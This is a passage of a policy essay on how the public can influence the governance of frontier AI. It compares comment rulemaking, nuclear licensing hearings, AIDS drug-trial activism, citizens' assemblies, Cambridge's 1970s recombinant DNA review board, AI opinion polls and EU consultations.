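Regulators and campaigners have acted without waiting for Congress. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

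The FTC has no special authority over AI, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving its customers, so this power could make some voluntary commitments enforceable. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order and can then seek penalties of roughly $50,000 for each violation of that order. Such enforcement also gives developers a reason to promise less, since they cannot be accused of misrepresenting a safeguard they never mentioned.

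On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

The nonprofits face two difficulties. California's main unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, though an organisation may qualify if it had to divert resources to deal with the conduct. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry under a general statute when the state legislature has passed a specific law that allows frontier development to continue. But even an unsuccessful case could be useful if it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant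 documents, because the companies would have to show the plaintiffs what they knew about the risks and when.

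## How the public gets a say

People use the phrase "public input" to mean consent, influence or a veto. A person consents to a risk when they can refuse it for themselves, as a patient can refuse to join a drug trial. People influence a rule when officials hear their views and may act on them. They have a veto when a project cannot go ahead over their objection. Consent is impossible for the worst dangers of frontier AI, because nobody can opt out of an engineered epidemic. If decisions about those dangers need public authority to be legitimate, people need influence or a veto, and most formal methods of public input offer only influence.

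| Method | Who takes part | At what stage | Must officials respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment | Anyone | After an agency publishes a draft rule | Yes, to serious points, but they can reject them |
| Licensing hearing | People the plant could affect, and local governments | Before the regulator grants a licence | Yes, a board rules on each dispute it accepts |
| Advisory panel | Experts, and sometimes patients, whom the agency picks | During research or before a decision | Usually not |
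| Citizens' assembly | Residents drawn by lottery | Usually before anyone drafts a law | Only if the government has promised to |

### Whose comments change a rule

US agencies must consider public comments on a draft rule before making it final (*When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, The Regulatory Review). A court can throw out a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, but wealthier organisations have an advantage. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 264,709 comments on proposed rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies repeated more of their language when explaining the final rules. Organisations with more members had no such advantage. Legal and technical expertise accounted for much of the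 gap, but campaign donations did not. The study may overstate the influence of wealth, because an agency can repeat a bank's words without doing what it asked.

*Comments That Count* (2026) examines letters sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as it wrote rules on how companies govern themselves. Letters from listed companies were more likely to lead to major changes in the rules, especially if they favoured managers. When the commission cited a company's letter and made the change it sought, that company's share price tended to fall, apparently because investors thought the managers had gained at their expense.

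Members of the public often take part through mass campaigns, in which an advocacy group drafts a letter and thousands of people send it. Brookings' *More than spam* found campaigns on 57 of 359 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2007 and 2014. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry, but only 25% of theirs addressed a specific part of the rule, compared with 45% of industry's. The data could not show whether any campaign changed a rule, and *Policy Influence* found little evidence that such campaigns directly help. According to Shapiro's *When Will They Listen*, agencies make changes in response to more than half of the comments that ask only for clearer wording, but they are less willing to change the policy. Carpenter and colleagues suggest giving poorer organisations legal and technical help, which would probably be more effective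 than sending more form letters.

### Hearings on nuclear plants

People who live near a proposed reactor can comment on it and can also challenge the evidence at a licensing hearing. They normally have 60 days after the official notice to apply, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Public Involvement in Hearings*. They must show that the plant could affect them and raise a specific dispute, supported by facts or expert opinion. The commission adopted the second requirement to prevent abuse of the hearings, but the requirement also shuts out worried people who cannot afford an expert.

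Nuclear licensing boards can refuse a licence but hardly ever do. A board first did so in January 1984, because it doubted the quality of contractors' work at the Byron plant in Illinois. The plant got its licence later that year, after more inspections and another hearing, so its opponents had won closer checks but had not stopped it. Opponents of the Shoreham plant did stop it, but through the state's refusal to help plan an evacuation rather than through a hearing.

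In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed limiting participation in contested licensing hearings to people with a direct legal stake, which would end its discretion to admit others. It also proposed requiring organisations to have a lawyer, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). The lawyer requirement could matter more to a small local group, because the agency had rarely used its discretion to admit others.

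### AIDS activists and drug trials

On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters, led by the activist group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters. They wanted faster access to experimental AIDS drugs and objected to trials that gave dying patients a placebo. Later that month the FDA announced a quicker route for drugs against life-threatening diseases, though the White House had also been pressing for one. In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who directed much of the government's AIDS research, backed a "parallel track" that would give experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. Activists then won seats on the committees that planned the government's AIDS trials.

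The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how AIDS activists taught themselves virology and statistics until researchers took them seriously. The activists also knew, as the researchers did not, that patients who thought a trial was unfair shared their pills or secretly took other drugs, which spoiled the results. Trials that patients found acceptable could therefore produce better evidence.

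Some activists later decided that the FDA was approving drugs too quickly. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which grew out of ACT UP, asked the agency not to rush approval of a new drug, saquinavir, because earlier fast approvals had left patients unsure which drugs worked. Patients could at least decide for themselves whether to risk taking an unproven drug, while bystanders who might be hurt by an AI accident would have no choice about the risk.

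A seat on an advisory panel also doesn't guarantee that the agency will follow the panel's advice. From 2008 to 2015, the FDA went against about one in five of its expert committees' recommendations.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, drawn by lottery to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss the issue over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 had 99 members and a judge as chair. It recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum. The Irish parliament had arranged in advance for the government to respond to every recommendation.

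France's climate convention had less success. Its 150 members made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others. Neither assembly could make law or stop anything itself, but in France the final decision lay with politicians rather than with voters, as it had in Ireland.

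### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA and join pieces from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned an experiment with a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Other scientists feared that the virus's genes might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and others called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. The following February about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on how the research could resume (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The left-wing group Science for the People, which had no representative there, sent an open letter demanding public participation.

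On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar discussions. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4, with P4 the most secure, and required researchers to use weakened microbes for some work. Researchers who took NIH money had to follow them, but private companies did not.

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in the middle of Cambridge. It had announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified advertisements, which referred to plans to "renovate" some space but not to recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how a newspaper story that June alerted the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing critic of Harvard, to the plan. After two packed hearings, the city council voted five to four in July for a three-month moratorium,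 which it later extended by another three. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* says the moratorium applied only to P3 and P4 experiments, while Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work.

#### The review board

The council also asked for a board to study the danger. The city manager, James Sullivan, picked residents who did no laboratory research, including an infectious disease doctor, a structural engineer, a nurse, a nun who worked at a hospital and a former mayor. He explained his choice in a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976). He ruled out a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and he thought few who understood the subject had an open mind. He also ruled out a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the rest.

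The board could hire consultants and ask for laboratory plans. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the P3 research go ahead with safeguards somewhat stricter than the federal ones.

Vellucci proposed a complete ban, which failed, and then voted with everyone else for the board's proposals, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) did the following:

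- It made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies.
- It banned the most dangerous experiments, including any that needed a P4 laboratory.
- It required specially weakened microbes for all P3 work.
- It put technicians and a local resident on each institution's safety committee.
- It made laboratories train their staff, test microbes for resistance to antibiotics, monitor workers' health and report unusual illnesses.
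- It created a city committee to review and inspect the research.

The fine for breaking the rules was $200 a day, or $73,000 for a full year, which Harvard could easily have paid. The city could also close the laboratory, which was the serious penalty.

#### How well did the residents judge?

Neither the board nor the scientists could calculate the chance of an accident. But the board's members could compare the experts' answers and ask practical questions, such as who would train the technicians and who would notice if one fell ill. Matthew Meselson and George Wald, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the argument, both praised the board's work, according to The Harvard Crimson.

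David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that the city's rules banned experiments that the NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says that almost all the debate concerned accidents and that people ignored deliberate misuse. Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold city permits and that nobody has linked the research to a public health crisis. That is reassuring about the technology but doesn't prove that the local rules prevented anything, because places without them have avoided such a crisis too.

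Companies came to value having settled DNA rules. In 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge partly because the city had already had its dispute over them. A rival, the Genetics Institute, gave up on neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, after 200 residents came to question the company's plans. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own regulations. Khan similarly argues that formal procedures for changing AI rules help companies to plan. But public attention did not last. In 1978 Cambridge accidentally repealed its DNA rules while passing another ordinance, and the mistake came to light when Biogen asked about opening a laboratory there.

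Much of Cambridge's success depended on the place. Harvard and MIT could not leave, whereas an AI developer can train its next model in another state or country. Even in 1977, councillor Barbara Ackermann warned that scientists who could not work in their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont". The board also started from detailed federal guidelines and heard scientists disagree in public, while much of the evidence about frontier models is secret. People still discuss Cambridge because it went well, so it is a poor guide to how such boards usually perform.

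### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Polls reach far more people than any panel, but officials do not have to respond to them and the answers depend heavily on the question. The table covers surveys by Gallup, the Pew Research Center, Morning Consult and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Pew asked its question in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025.

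| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Pew, published 2025 | 5,410 US adults | Is the greater worry that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
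| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until proven safe, or never |
| Morning Consult, 2026 | Republican voters | Do you support Trump's plan to test AI models before release? | 47% strongly support, 5% strongly oppose |

Support for AI rules in Gallup's survey depended on how the question was framed. About 97% of people wanted some kind of rules for AI safety. The figure fell to 80% when the question mentioned slower development, and only a little over half wanted the government to write the rules for private companies. None of the questions mentioned losing ground to China or waiting longer for new medicines, either of which might have lowered support further.

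The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe and people who never want it, and a law could not satisfy both groups. The Morning Consult question named the president, which may have encouraged Republicans to agree. *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (Urwin, 2026) reports that result without giving the full wording or the number of people polled. It also says that more than 70% wanted the law to require independent testing, but Trump's June order left testing voluntary.

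These polls are good evidence that most Americans want some limits on AI, but they reveal little about which limits people want. People who want rules also may not trust the government to write them. In another Pew survey, in 2025, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not.

### Asking the public about AI

The European Union has run larger consultations on AI rules. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting its code of practice for general-purpose models, which went through three drafts before the final version. The leading developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. An early draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made this optional, despite protests from civil society groups.

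The European Commission also consulted for a month in 2025 on which models the law should cover. It first suggested a threshold of 10²² training operations for a general-purpose model. After the consultation, it raised this to 10²³, which left out many smaller models. The published documents do not show whose arguments were decisive.

Citizens' assemblies on AI have had less effect. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents in early 2024, after EU negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly in its first interim report and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) reported a call for a permanent assembly, made at an event with 99 participants. They came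 from organisations in various sectors, so they were not a random sample of the public.

Developers have also experimented with asking the public how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a test model on the results, and the model showed less bias than one trained on the company's own principles and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later gave its Claude 3 models one principle from the exercise, on treating people with disabilities well. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their views with its rules for how models should behave, and changed some of those rules.

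These exercises had a small influence on how chatbots respond. Neither company asked the participants whether to train or release a more powerful model, and each decided for itself which suggestions to adopt.

### Knowledge, money, delay and secrecy

Most people know little about frontier AI, and answering a quick poll doesn't teach them more. A panel that spends 100 hours on a subject, as the Cambridge board did, can learn enough to question experts. Lack of knowledge may also matter less for the broad question of whether to regulate. Pew also put its question to about 1,000 AI experts, and 56% feared that regulation would not go far enough, almost the same share as among the public. Ordinary people are less able to design tests or spot unfamiliar dangers, so a panel would need technical staff who don't work for the developers.

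Organised interests have the greatest advantage in written comments, where skilled lawyers matter more than the number of people commenting. A lottery prevents companies from choosing who sits in an assembly, but companies can still influence the assembly through the experts it hears. Sullivan's solution was to let the board call its own witnesses and hire its own advisers.

Public participation can also cause delay. The NRC (2026) says that contested hearings have often run well past the 12 to 18 months it now has for a whole licensing decision. The common complaint that uncontested hearings take too much staff time is a weaker argument against participation, because no opponent is challenging the application and so the public does not cause the work. The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that preparing for one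 of these hearings took about 1,500 staff hours, compared with 18,000 for the whole review.

Cambridge took seven months to get from the moratorium to the ordinance. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of the software tasks AI models can handle would nearly quadruple in that time, so convening a new panel for each model would be too slow. A permanent assembly could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what should trigger a halt, and a regulator could apply those decisions to each model.

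Secrecy is a harder problem. The tests under Trump's June order are classified, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass. The public can't comment on tests it isn't allowed to see. The government could keep the test questions secret but still publish what a model must not be able to do, how many models failed and what happened to those models. In nuclear hearings, people who need sensitive security information to argue their case can apply to see it under a confidentiality order. A few citizens with security clearance could check classified AI tests in the same way, but they couldn't tell everyone else what they had seen.
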